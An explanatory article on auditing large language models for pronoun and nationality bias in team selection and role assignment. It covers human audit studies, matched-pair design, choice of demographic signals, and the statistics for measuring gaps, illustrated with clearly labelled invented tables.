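# Auditing Language Models for Pronoun and Nationality Bias in Assigning People to Roles

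## Staffing by language model and the audit study

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions. An employer who needs a project team can give a model a list of candidates and a list of jobs and ask who should do each job. Researchers have begun to test whether the answer depends on things that should not matter, such as a candidate's listed pronouns or country of origin. Their main tool is the audit study, in which they give a decision-maker candidates who differ in a demographic signal, such as "(they/them)" after a name or "Lagos, Nigeria" in a biography, and compare the decisions. Social scientists developed this method to study human employers, decades before large language models existed.

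The employer's request is ordinary text, called a prompt. A staffing prompt contains an instruction ("choose six people for this software project and give each a role"), then the candidates' profiles, then the roles to fill. A profile is all the text the model receives about one candidate. It may be a full résumé or two lines from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The model returns a list of names with a role beside each.

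A language model given the same staffing prompt twice may choose different teams, because it writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely continuation. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used temperature zero to audit fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, so that each profile got one fixed verdict. At ordinary settings, researchers learn little from a single answer and have to run the same prompt many times.

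Most hiring audits give the model a simpler task than staffing a team. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it a job posting and one candidate, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, gave the model a résumé and an interview transcript and asked for a written summary, then for scores from 1 to 5, ending with an overall hiring recommendation. In both studies the model judges one person at a time and could in principle approve everyone. A team has a fixed number of places, so the model must choose between candidates. If it has to fill six places from twenty candidates, a preference too weak to change any yes to a no can still determine who gets the last place.

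### Two decisions in one answer

A staffing answer contains two decisions: who joins the team (selection) and which job each selected candidate does (role assignment). A gap, meaning a difference between groups in either direction, can appear in one decision but not the other.

In a hypothetical example, an employer has twenty equally qualified candidates, ten who list "she/her" and ten who list "they/them". The employer asks a language model to pick a team of ten people, with two leads, four developers and four testers.

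| Pronouns listed | Candidates | Selected | Lead | Developer | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she/her | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| they/them | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The model selects half of each group for the team, but it makes both leads members of one group and all four testers members of the other. Anyone who checks only selection will report equal treatment. One such team could be due to chance, but if the pattern held over thousands of runs, the model would be assigning roles by pronoun even though it selected both groups at the same rate, and the difference would show up later in pay and promotion.

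### Audit studies of human employers

Audits solve a problem that arises because employers see more than researchers do. A researcher with survey data can compare Black and White workers who have the same recorded schooling and experience, but an employer may have noticed something that the survey left out. If that feature differs between the groups and affects the employer's decision, it is a confounder, and the researcher can mistake its effect for discrimination.

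In early audit studies, researchers matched pairs of applicants, one White and one Black or Hispanic, on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, trained them for several days, and sent them to interview for real jobs. The minority applicants tended to do worse. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list the objections to these tests. Training cannot make two people identical. The applicants also knew what the study was about and could unintentionally act in ways that produced the expected result. Finally, the method cost so much that researchers used few pairs, so one badly matched pair could determine a finding.

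Written applications avoid most of these problems. British researchers had been sending out fictitious ones since around 1970, and Bertrand and Mullainathan did so on a large scale in the United States. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among White Americans or one common among Black Americans. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were statistically distinctive in the records but which many people did not identify as Black.

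Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a rate 50% higher for the White-sounding names. Because the résumés were assigned names at random, nothing else about them can explain the difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

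Few advertisements showed any difference between the groups. In 83% of cases the employer called nobody, and in another 5% the employer called equal numbers from both groups. About 8% of employers favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. The whole gap comes from these few employers, so audits need thousands of applications.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They sent up to eight applications per job, in pairs with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name. About 24% of applications drew a response within 30 days, and Black-sounding names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite the same experiment for a gap of 1.6 points within employers, but it is better to compare a model with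 the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report.

Kline and colleagues tested each company repeatedly, so they could also compare companies. Their most useful result for anyone auditing a model is that men and women heard back equally often on average across all 108 firms, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The typical spread between firms was 2.7 points. An average gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that no firm discriminates, and the same is true of an average over several models.

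The experiment also varied pronouns, so it provides a rare human benchmark for audits of pronoun bias in language models. From the second of five rounds onward, a tenth of the résumés listed pronouns under the name. Half of these listed "they/them", and the other half listed "he/him" or "she/her", whichever was usual for the applicant's first name. "They/them" lowered the response rate by about 1.0 percentage point in the full sample, which was not statistically significant. Among the 72 firms present in every round, the estimated reduction was 1.7 points and was significant at the 5% level. But "he/him" and "she/her" lowered the rate by about as much as "they/them" did, 1.4 points in the full sample. Any effect may therefore be a penalty for listing pronouns at all, but too few résumés listed them to establish this.

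Both experiments end at the first response to an application. Bertrand and Mullainathan say they could not infer job offers or wages from callbacks, and neither experiment could observe what work a successful applicant would have done. The experiments so provide a human benchmark for selection but not for role assignment.

### Putting a model in the employer's place

Kline and colleagues sent applications for more than a year, used software to fill in the companies' web forms, and waited a day or two between pairs so that employers would not notice. Auditing a model requires none of this. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, put the cost of 1,000 judgements of a résumé against a job at between $0.80 and $21, depending on the model. At those prices, one judgement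 for each application Kline and colleagues sent would cost roughly $70 to $1,800 in total. Gao and colleagues collected 48,048 verdicts on race from each of their fourteen models, or about 670,000 in all, eight times the number of applications in the field experiment.

Testing a model also allows a cleaner comparison than testing an employer. An employer who reads the same résumé twice under two names will remember the first reading, but a researcher can give a model the two versions in separate sessions, so that each profile serves as its own control. Gaebler and colleagues first had a model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. They found some differences between groups, but could not tell whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications. To separate the two, they made eight versions of each application, changing the name, the pronouns and other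 hints of race and sex. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, then rated women moderately above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above White ones.

That is the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found in people, and it is not limited to one study. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the human gap. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, so auditors cannot infer a model's bias from studies of people or from earlier models.

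An audit of a language model measures how the model answers a particular prompt. An employer who phones an applicant has decided to spend time on that person, but a model's "yes" in a test commits no one to anything. The researcher wrote the prompt and chose the settings, and no recruiter could overrule the model. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the school district in their study did not use algorithms to rate applicants. How an applicant fares at a company that uses the same model also depends on the company's instructions, software and staff. Gaebler and colleagues therefore want a separate audit for each specific use, and they point to other studies of models that found gaps in the opposite direction.

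Audits that swap names and pronouns, whether they test people or models, can miss bias based on the rest of an application. If hiring software deleted names and pronouns before the model read an application, such an audit would correctly find that swapping them made no difference. But Gaebler and colleagues found that models could accurately guess applicants' race and sex from applications with those details removed. A model could still mark people down for a group it inferred from the remaining text.

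### How many employers do this

The most informative survey of AI use is *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, questioned its research panel in December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% said their organisation used AI in human resources, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources. Most of the common uses were routine, such as extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews. The percentages are approximate because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

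Commercial surveys produce much higher figures, but they disagree with one another. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, polled 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring-team members and reports that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% use it to screen résumés. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes another poll for the same company, in which only 35% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies used AI to screen or rank applications. The headline of MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) gives the share of employers using AI in hiring decisions as 73%. By contrast, Avature, which sells recruiting software, found that most organisations had not yet built AI into the workflows that support hiring. Differences in question wording and choice of respondents probably explain much of the gap between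 Resume Genius's two screening figures.

A deeper limitation of all these surveys is that they count "AI", which includes language models as well as older software that matches keywords or ranks applicants by formula. The results suggest that a substantial minority of American employers, and a majority of the largest, use some AI in human resources, and that screening is among its more common uses. None of the surveys measured how much of that screening language models do.

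There is little evidence on role assignment. The closest figures are about "algorithmic management", software that takes over part of a manager's job. The OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. Its category of tools that instruct workers includes software that allocates work activities or assigns clients to employees. About 90% of the American managers said their firms had such tools, compared with an average of 69% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 25% in Japan. But the category also includes shift scheduling, and the OECD notes that the tools need not involve AI.

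Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower figures. Desmarais (2025) reports a study for the European Commission in which a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers previously made. In the United States, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that around a third of working adults reported automated management of their tasks and schedules. But giving a warehouse worker the next order is very different from deciding who leads a software team. In SHRM's survey, talent management, probably the category closest to that second decision, was among the areas where organisations had adopted AI least.

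None of these organisations asked employers whether a language model decides who gets which role, so audits of role assignment test a use whose frequency these surveys did not measure. Some employers may well use a model this way, since it takes only a pasted list and a sentence of instruction.

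## Profiles that differ only in pronouns or country

A matched pair is two profiles that are identical except for one signal. When the model is choosing a team, the rest of the prompt must also stay the same, including the instruction, the roles, the other candidates and the order of the list. Suppose the fourth developer in a list of ten has "(she/her)" after the name. An auditor runs the prompt several thousand times, each time in a new session, then changes the tag to "(they/them)" and does the same again. If the developer makes the team in 60% of the first runs and 50% of the second, the new tag caused the ten-point drop, because nothing else changed.

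The order in which candidates are listed can affect a model's choice, which is easy to overlook. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favoured the first of two strong candidates, the second of two weaker ones, and the middle candidate when there were three. These preferences were mostly stronger than the models' gender preferences. An auditor should therefore test both profiles in a pair at the same list position, then repeat the test at other positions.

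An auditor can also use matched pairs when the model has to choose between two people. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models two different CVs for the same job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again in a fresh session. Each matched pair consists of the same CV under the two names, not the two CVs in one prompt.

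Audits of human employers rarely compare profiles that differ only in pronouns or country, even with written applications, because an employer who receives two applications must believe they come from two people. Eames (2024), in *Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)*, made the two résumés in each pair visibly different and relied on random assignment to even out the differences.

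### Comparing real people instead

The alternative is to collect real profiles, group them by pronouns or country, and see whom the model selects. Take two developers, A, who lists "she/her", and B, who lists "they/them", and let *R* be the share of runs in which the model selects a given profile with given pronouns. The gap between them has two parts:

*R*(she, A) − *R*(they, B) = [*R*(she, A) − *R*(they, A)] + [*R*(they, A) − *R*(they, B)]

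The first bracket is the effect of changing only A's pronouns, which a matched pair measures. The second is the difference between A's and B's profiles when both list the same pronouns. For example, A may have more experience or write better. Comparing real people gives only the sum of the two brackets.

Among the real teaching applicants in the study by Gaebler and colleagues, Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score of 5 more often than White applicants did, but they received a score of at least 4 less often. The direction of the difference therefore depended on the cut-off, though the estimates were imprecise.

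Researchers try to remove the second bracket by recording features such as experience and education, then using regression to estimate the gap between people with the same recorded features. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) did this with real GitHub profiles in *Once Upon a Team*, but they caution that features taken from a biography only approximate a developer's skill.

Adjustment works if the recorded features capture every difference that affects the decision. Auditors of models have an advantage here, because the model's only input is the prompt, which the researcher has in full. But a regression needs numbers, and turning a biography into numbers discards most of its content. "Led the rewrite of a national payment system" and "helped with some payment software now and then" have the same number of words and mention the same field. If developers in one country more often write the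 first kind of sentence, the regression will attribute the effect of that wording to their country, and collecting more profiles will not correct the error. Adjustment also cannot make up for having too few people in a group. If a sample includes only a few Nigerian developers who list "they/them", the estimate for them depends largely on the regression's assumptions.

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) addresses another worry, that researchers may adjust for something that discrimination has already affected. If open-source projects unfairly reject more code from Nigerian developers, a researcher who compares only developers with equal numbers of accepted contributions will miss that unfairness. The comparison is acceptable for testing whether the model treats equal profiles equally, but not for measuring how Nigerian developers fare overall.

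Matched pairs also miss the effect of traits that usually accompany a person's group. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) separates the effect of changing only the group from the effect of changing the group together with those traits. For example, one French study compared a Muslim and a Christian applicant who were both of Senegalese origin. This isolated religion but left out the people at the centre of the French debate, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. The choice of which effect to measure can determine the finding. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates if the candidates' other traits varied as they do between the groups, but showed no detectable preference if those traits were equal.

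The same choice arises in staffing. A model that undervalues Indian universities would pass a test that changes only the location line. To detect this bias, an auditor could hold skills and experience equal and let the university vary with the country. This test would still measure a causal effect, because the auditor decides what each profile contains, but it would be the combined effect of country and university. Isolating the effect of country requires a strict matched pair, in which only the location line differs.

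### Ways to signal pronouns and country

Auditors have used several kinds of signal, and most of them convey more than the auditor intends.

| Signal | Example | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun tag after a gender-neutral name | Riley Carter (they/them) | The candidate chose to list pronouns |
| Gendered name | Emily Carter | Age, class, ethnicity |
| Pronoun inside a sentence | "She maintains a job scheduler" | With "they", possibly more than one person |
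| Pronoun field on a real profile | Pronouns: they/them | Nothing by itself, but the rest of the profile differs too |
| Changed location line | Lagos, Nigeria | Time zone, pay, right to work |
| Stated nationality | "a Nigerian developer" | Citizenship or ancestry |
| Name typical of a country | Santhosh | Gender, religion, sometimes caste |

A tag after the name is the most precise way to signal pronouns, because a first name can suggest a man or a woman but cannot show that someone uses "they/them". *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) puts "(he/him)", "(she/her)" and "(they/them)" after each of 25 gender-neutral names.

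Names are more natural but less precise. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) warns that names associated with race are also associated with social class, and may suggest age, nationality or religion. Models may also favour a particular name for no obvious reason, as *Fragile Preferences* found, so auditors need many names per group. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 80 first names, half male and half female, for each of five racial and ethnic groups. It also examined Indian surnames that signal caste, which shows how hard it would be to choose one "typical" Indian name.

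Pronouns inside sentences usually accompany other signals. Some teachers in the study by Gaebler and colleagues had quoted students or colleagues talking about them. The researchers changed "she" to "he" in those passages, along with the name and the title, so their results show the combined effect of these changes and not the effect of pronouns alone. Other tests make the pronoun part of the result instead of the input. Parziale and colleagues describe an earlier test of this kind, which recorded how often a model linked each of 56 software tasks to "he". It measures an association, not how the model treats a candidate.

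GitHub users enter their own pronouns and location on their profiles. An auditor can compare real people by grouping profiles according to these entries, or edit one entry to create a matched pair of profiles that differ only in that entry. *Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?* (Nakano, Shimari and colleagues, 2024) used the second method, editing the location.

### Nationality labels and typical names

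The form of the signal can greatly change the result. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, tested this with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of short stories about two people, each followed by a multiple-choice question. In one story, the final two candidates for a job are "an Italian and an African", and the narrator has to look up their criminal records. The question is who was arrested for links to organised crime. The story does not give the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown", and a model that picks the Italian has followed a stereotype. A longer version of each story includes the answer.

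The researchers replaced the labels with first names, so that "Indian family" became "Santhosh's family" and "Iraqi family" became "Hussein's family". They collected ten names, five female and five male, for each of 68 nationalities, and drew from them at random three times to produce 9,240 prompts. They then tested six models on both versions of the benchmark.

The bias score for stories without an answer is the share of questions on which the model picks the stereotyped person, minus the share on which it picks the other person. A score of zero means that the model picks the two equally often or never picks either.

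| Model | Correct, labels | Correct, names | Bias score, labels | Bias score, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.2% | 85.7% | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet | 82.2% | 88.4% | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| Claude Haiku | 38.1% | 40.6% | 0.290 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.9% | 85.2% | 0.057 | 0.027 |

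Using names instead of labels lowered every model's bias score, by between 53% and 86%. In the clearest example, Claude Haiku guessed almost as often with names (59% of questions) as with labels (62%), but its guesses followed the stereotypes less. It picked the stereotyped person on about 45% of all questions with labels and 34% with names, while its choice of the other person rose from about 17% to 25%. When the story supplied the answer, bias scores were close to zero with both labels and names.

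There are two plausible explanations. A name may be a weak signal of nationality. Pelosio and colleagues point out that "Mohammed" is now among the most common names for newborns in Britain, so a model may not connect it with any one country. Or the model may recognise the nationality but react to it less than to an explicit label. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit labels may trigger stereotypes more readily because training data ties them more directly to generalisations about groups. The bias scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an auditor could start by asking each model which country each name suggests. Gaebler and colleagues ran a similar check on their own signals, and in most cases the models identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

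The benchmark tests stereotypes in short stories rather than hiring decisions, and some of the models may have seen it in training. Even so, the drop is large enough that a gap measured with names should not be compared directly with one measured with nationality labels.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about race and gender in a much larger experiment, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay or the law. They signalled the user's group by name, dialect, earlier conversation or a plain label, and measured how each signal shifted the answers. The shifts had a correlation of about 0.98 when different races were signalled in the same way, but only about 0.66 when the same race was signalled in different ways. When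 GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others. The experiment studied people asking for advice, not candidates, and did not vary country, but it is a strong reason to test more than one kind of signal.

### One developer in nine versions

To study pronouns and country together, an auditor needs every combination of the two. For example, an invented GitHub profile could have the username "tidycommit" and the biography "Backend developer with six years' experience in Python and Go. Maintains an open-source job scheduler." Neither the username nor the biography suggests a gender or a country. The auditor fills in the pronoun field with "he/him", "she/her" or "they/them" and the location field with "United States", "India" or "Nigeria", which gives nine versions. The auditor then tests each version in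 a separate session, putting it in the same place in the same list of candidates.

The table gives invented results, as the share of runs in which the developer makes the team.

| Pronouns | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| he/him | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| she/her | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| they/them | 50% | 50% | 20% |

Comparing two versions in the same column isolates the effect of pronouns in that country, because nothing else differs. In the United States, changing "he/him" to "they/them" lowers the developer's result by ten points. Two versions in the same row differ only in country. For a developer who lists "he/him", changing the United States to Nigeria also lowers the result by ten points. The nine versions form 36 pairs, of which nine differ only in pronouns and nine only in country. The other 18 differ in both and are not matched pairs. For example, the 40-point gap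 between "he/him" in the United States and "they/them" in Nigeria does not by itself show the effect of either signal.

Pronouns and country interact if the effect of one depends on the other. The drop from "he/him" to "they/them" is 10 points in the United States and 30 in Nigeria, so the interaction is 20 points. Comparing countries gives the same result, because the drop from the United States to Nigeria is 10 points with "he/him" and 30 with "they/them". An auditor who varied pronouns only on American profiles, and country only on "he/him" profiles, would find two 10-point drops and miss the extra 20 points. An average would also mislead, because the average drop for "they/them" across the three countries is about 17 points, which is not the true figure for any of them.

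Measuring an interaction requires four selection rates instead of the two used for a simple gap, so the auditor needs roughly twice as many runs of each version for the same precision. The auditor also needs many profiles, each in all nine versions, because a model may respond unusually to any one biography.

Eames (2025) tested human employers this way in *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring*, combining male and female first names with "they/them". The study found similar levels of discrimination against both groups of nonbinary applicants.

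### Where the design can go wrong

All nine versions list pronouns, and listing any pronouns is itself a signal, so the auditor also needs a version that lists none. In the earlier experiment, Eames sent 3,985 pairs of résumés to American employers in 2023. One résumé in each pair listed pronouns and the other did not. "They/them" lowered the rate of positive responses by 5.4 to 5.5 percentage points compared with no pronouns, but by only 3.6 to 3.8 points compared with "he/him" or "she/her". Eames attributes roughly two thirds of the penalty to nonbinary identity and the rest to the act of listing pronouns. This split is uncertain because there was only weak evidence that listing "he/him" or "she/her" lowered the rate of positive responses.

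Models may favour candidates who list their pronouns. Rozado added "he/him" or "she/her" to one of two candidates, matching the gender of the name, and the models chose that candidate 53% of the time. Rozado did not test "they/them", but if a model slightly favours anyone who lists pronouns and slightly disfavours "they/them", an auditor who compares "they/them" only with a blank field could find no gap. Outside hiring, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that any cue about a person's identity raised or lowered models' scores on most of its datasets. An auditor should therefore include a blank location as well, which raises the number of versions from nine to sixteen.

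"They" can also be plural, so a model that receives "They built the job scheduler" may attribute the work to a team and give the candidate less credit. Putting the pronouns in a tag or a separate field avoids this ambiguity, but the model may still misinterpret them. Gerszberg and colleagues, whose models included Llama 2 and GPT-4, suspected that some had not correctly interpreted "they/them" on a résumé. An auditor can ask the model how many people the profile describes and which pronouns the candidate uses. A correct answer shows that the model can interpret the signal when asked, but not that it uses the signal when picking a team. If an audit finds no gap, the model may have recognized the pronouns but not used them, or it may not have recognized them at all.

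A country named on a profile may suggest more than nationality. "Nigeria", for example, may suggest a time zone, an expected salary or the need for a work permit. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that people who learn one fact about a case change their beliefs about other facts. When told that a country is a democracy, they also revise their guess about where it is. The auditor can address assumptions about location by stating in the job description that the work is remote, that everyone works the same hours for the same pay, and that all candidates may legally do the job. Comparing results with and without that statement would show how much of the gap depends on such assumptions. The statement is better placed in the job description than in the profiles, where a line about work permits would be another signal.

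The rest of a profile may also contradict the new location. If the biography mentions a job in an office in Austin, the model may give less weight to a stated location of Lagos. Nakano and colleagues removed biographies that mentioned places before they swapped locations. When Gaebler and colleagues changed race and gender, they went further by removing references to husbands, wives and ethnic background and replacing each applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random. Some combinations are unusual without being contradictory. A developer with a Polish name can live in Lagos, and Leavitt argues that such atypical cases are still well defined. But the result describes Nigerian residents with Polish names, who are not the people most readers will have in mind. A neutral username avoids this problem, and an auditor who wants to study names can vary them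 as a third signal.

Finally, a country signal can mean three different things. "Lagos, Nigeria" in a location field gives a developer's residence, "Nigerian citizen" gives citizenship, and "born in Nigeria" gives national origin. A Canadian citizen who was born in Lagos and lives in London has a different country for each. Parziale and colleagues describe their aims in terms of "country of origin", but they collected the locations that GitHub users had declared. The labels in the benchmark that Pelosio and colleagues used are even less precise, since "Irish" can refer to citizenship or ancestry, and "African" is not a nationality. An auditor who changes a location line tests residence, and would need other versions of the profile to test citizenship or birthplace.

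## Measuring gaps in selection and in roles

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 matched pairs of developer profiles. Each pair has a "he/him" version and a "they/them" version, and the model picks a team once for each version. The following results are invented.

| | They/them version selected | They/them version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He/him version selected | 520 | 90 | 610 |
| He/him version rejected | 50 | 340 | 390 |
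| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

The model selected 61% of the he/him versions and 57% of the they/them versions. An auditor can express that gap in several ways that give readers quite different impressions.

The rate difference is one rate minus the other, here 4 percentage points. If 25 developers changed their tag from "he/him" to "they/them", on balance one of them would lose a place. With matched pairs, the whole difference comes from profiles whose two versions had different results, since (90 − 50) / 1,000 also gives 4 points. The 2.12-point race gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo arose in the same way, because the model approved only the White-sounding version in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-sounding version in 443.

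The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Here it is 0.57 / 0.61, or 0.93. The American "four-fifths rule", a regulator's rule of thumb and not a definition of discrimination, flags ratios of 0.80 or lower. The they/them rate would have to fall below 49% to be flagged. The ratio also depends on how selective the model is. The same 4-point gap between rates of 10% and 6% would give a ratio of 0.60, well below the threshold.

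Odds are the number selected divided by the number rejected. They are 610 / 390 = 1.56 for "he/him" and 570 / 430 = 1.33 for "they/them", so the odds ratio for "they/them" is about 0.85. Studies report odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no results, produces them:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b* × (1 for they/them, 0 for he/him)

*P* is the chance of selection, and *e*^*b* is the odds ratio. The auditor can add experience, education and other features to the right-hand side. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of chances. If a candidate has a 60% chance of selection, an odds ratio of 0.5 lowers that to 43%, not 30%.

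### Whether the gap could be chance

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, some profiles would have split results even if the tag had no effect. Those accidental splits should favour each version about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test checks whether they do. With *b* = 90 profiles selected only as "he/him" and *c* = 50 selected only as "they/them", the statistic is:

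χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 39² / 140 ≈ 10.9

If the tag had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and 10.9 about one time in a thousand. The statistic doesn't use the 860 profiles that had the same result in both versions.

The "− 1" is a continuity correction, which adjusts for counts being whole numbers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it. They compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The corrected version raised false alarms 1.9% of the time on average instead of the intended 5%, so it is too cautious and misses real differences. In a medical study of 21 children, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance (the p-value) was 0.034 without the correction and 0.077 with it, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.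 With 140 split pairs, the choice hardly matters because the uncorrected statistic is 11.4.

The invented audit therefore shows a statistically clear gap, yet it easily passes the four-fifths rule. This is possible because McNemar's test checks whether there is a gap at all, while the four-fifths rule measures its size. Conversely, an audit of only 20 pairs with rates of 50% and 35% would fail the rule, although the gap is three profiles and could easily be chance.

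Ignoring the pairing would have hidden this gap. An auditor who treated the two columns of results as 2,000 separate people would estimate a gap of 4 points with a margin of error of 4.3 points, which includes zero. With the pairing, the margin is 2.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain for the similar case of two models that answer the same questions. The variance of a difference is:

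Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Strong profiles tend to do better than weak ones in both versions, so the covariance term is large, and only a paired analysis subtracts it from the variance of the gap.

Pairing also allows a second odds ratio. Dividing 50 by 90 gives 0.56, well below the 0.85 calculated above from the same table. The 0.85 compares the two groups as wholes, while the 0.56 estimates how the tag changes the odds for an individual profile. They differ because many profiles are so strong or so weak that the tag cannot change the result, and those profiles pull the group ratio toward 1. A reader who sees 0.56 in one study and 0.85 in another may therefore think the studies disagree when they only calculated different ratios.

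### Measuring gaps between roles

In a second hypothetical audit, the model has already selected 600 people who list "she/her" and 600 who list "he/him", and it now assigns each person one of three roles.

| Role | She/her | He/him |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 240 (40%) | 300 (50%) |
| Documentation | 180 (30%) | 150 (25%) |
| Coordination | 180 (30%) | 150 (25%) |

Logistic regression handles two outcomes, and here there are three. Multinomial regression extends it by choosing one role as the reference and fitting an equation for each of the others. With coding as the reference, the equation for documentation is:

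ln[*P*(documentation) / *P*(coding)] = *a* + *b* × (1 for she/her, 0 for he/him)

Coordination has its own *a* and *b*. The relative risk ratio is *e*^*b*, which an auditor can calculate by hand when there is one signal and no other features. The she/her group has 180 / 240 = 0.75 documentation jobs per coding job, and the he/him group has 150 / 300 = 0.50. The relative risk ratio for documentation against coding is therefore 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5.

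People who list "she/her" get documentation 30% of the time, compared with 25% for the comparison group, so they are 1.2 times as likely to get it. The relative risk ratio is 1.5 because it also reflects their smaller share in coding, so it doesn't mean they are 50% more likely to get documentation. *multinomial regression in short*, a statistics guide, warns that relative risk ratios overstate differences in this way, and more so as the outcome becomes more common.

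A relative risk ratio can even give the wrong direction for a gap. If the she/her group had 30% in coding, 20% in documentation and 50% in coordination, its ratio for documentation against coding would be 1.33, even though a smaller share of the she/her group than of the he/him group would be writing documentation. The ratio also depends on which role is the reference. With documentation as the reference in the original table, the ratio for coordination is exactly 1, and a reader who saw only that number would conclude that coordination shows no gap. Publishing each group's share in each role beside the ratios would prevent both errors.

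The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.5 would run from about 1.14 to 1.98 if all 1,200 assignments were independent, but assignments in a staffing audit seldom are.

### A fixed number of places

When a model must choose six of ten candidates, nine of the results determine the tenth. If the list has five candidates from each group, moving one place from a they/them candidate to a he/him candidate lowers the they/them selection rate by 20 points and raises the he/him rate by 20, which widens the gap by 40 points. Ordinary logistic regression treats the ten results as separate decisions, so it doesn't account for the same candidate having a better chance in a weak list than in a strong one.

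Conditional logit solves both problems by comparing candidates only with others in the same list. Each candidate *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ that depends on pronouns, experience and any other recorded features. If there is one place, the chance of getting it is the candidate's share of the total weight:

*P*(*i*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

If four candidates are equal except that one lists "they/them", and this halves that candidate's weight, their chance of selection falls from 25% to 14% (0.5 / 3.5), and each rival's chance rises to 29%. When a team of six is chosen from ten candidates, there are 210 possible teams. A team's weight is the product of its members' weights, and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all 210 teams. Anything that changes the weight of every candidate in a list by the same factor cancels out.

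The method also works for rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rank four applications at a time and analysed each ranking as a first choice from four, then a second from the remaining three, and so on. When two candidates compete for one place, the odds ratio and the impact ratio are equal. If the model picks the he/him candidate 55% of the time, both are 45 / 55, or 0.82.

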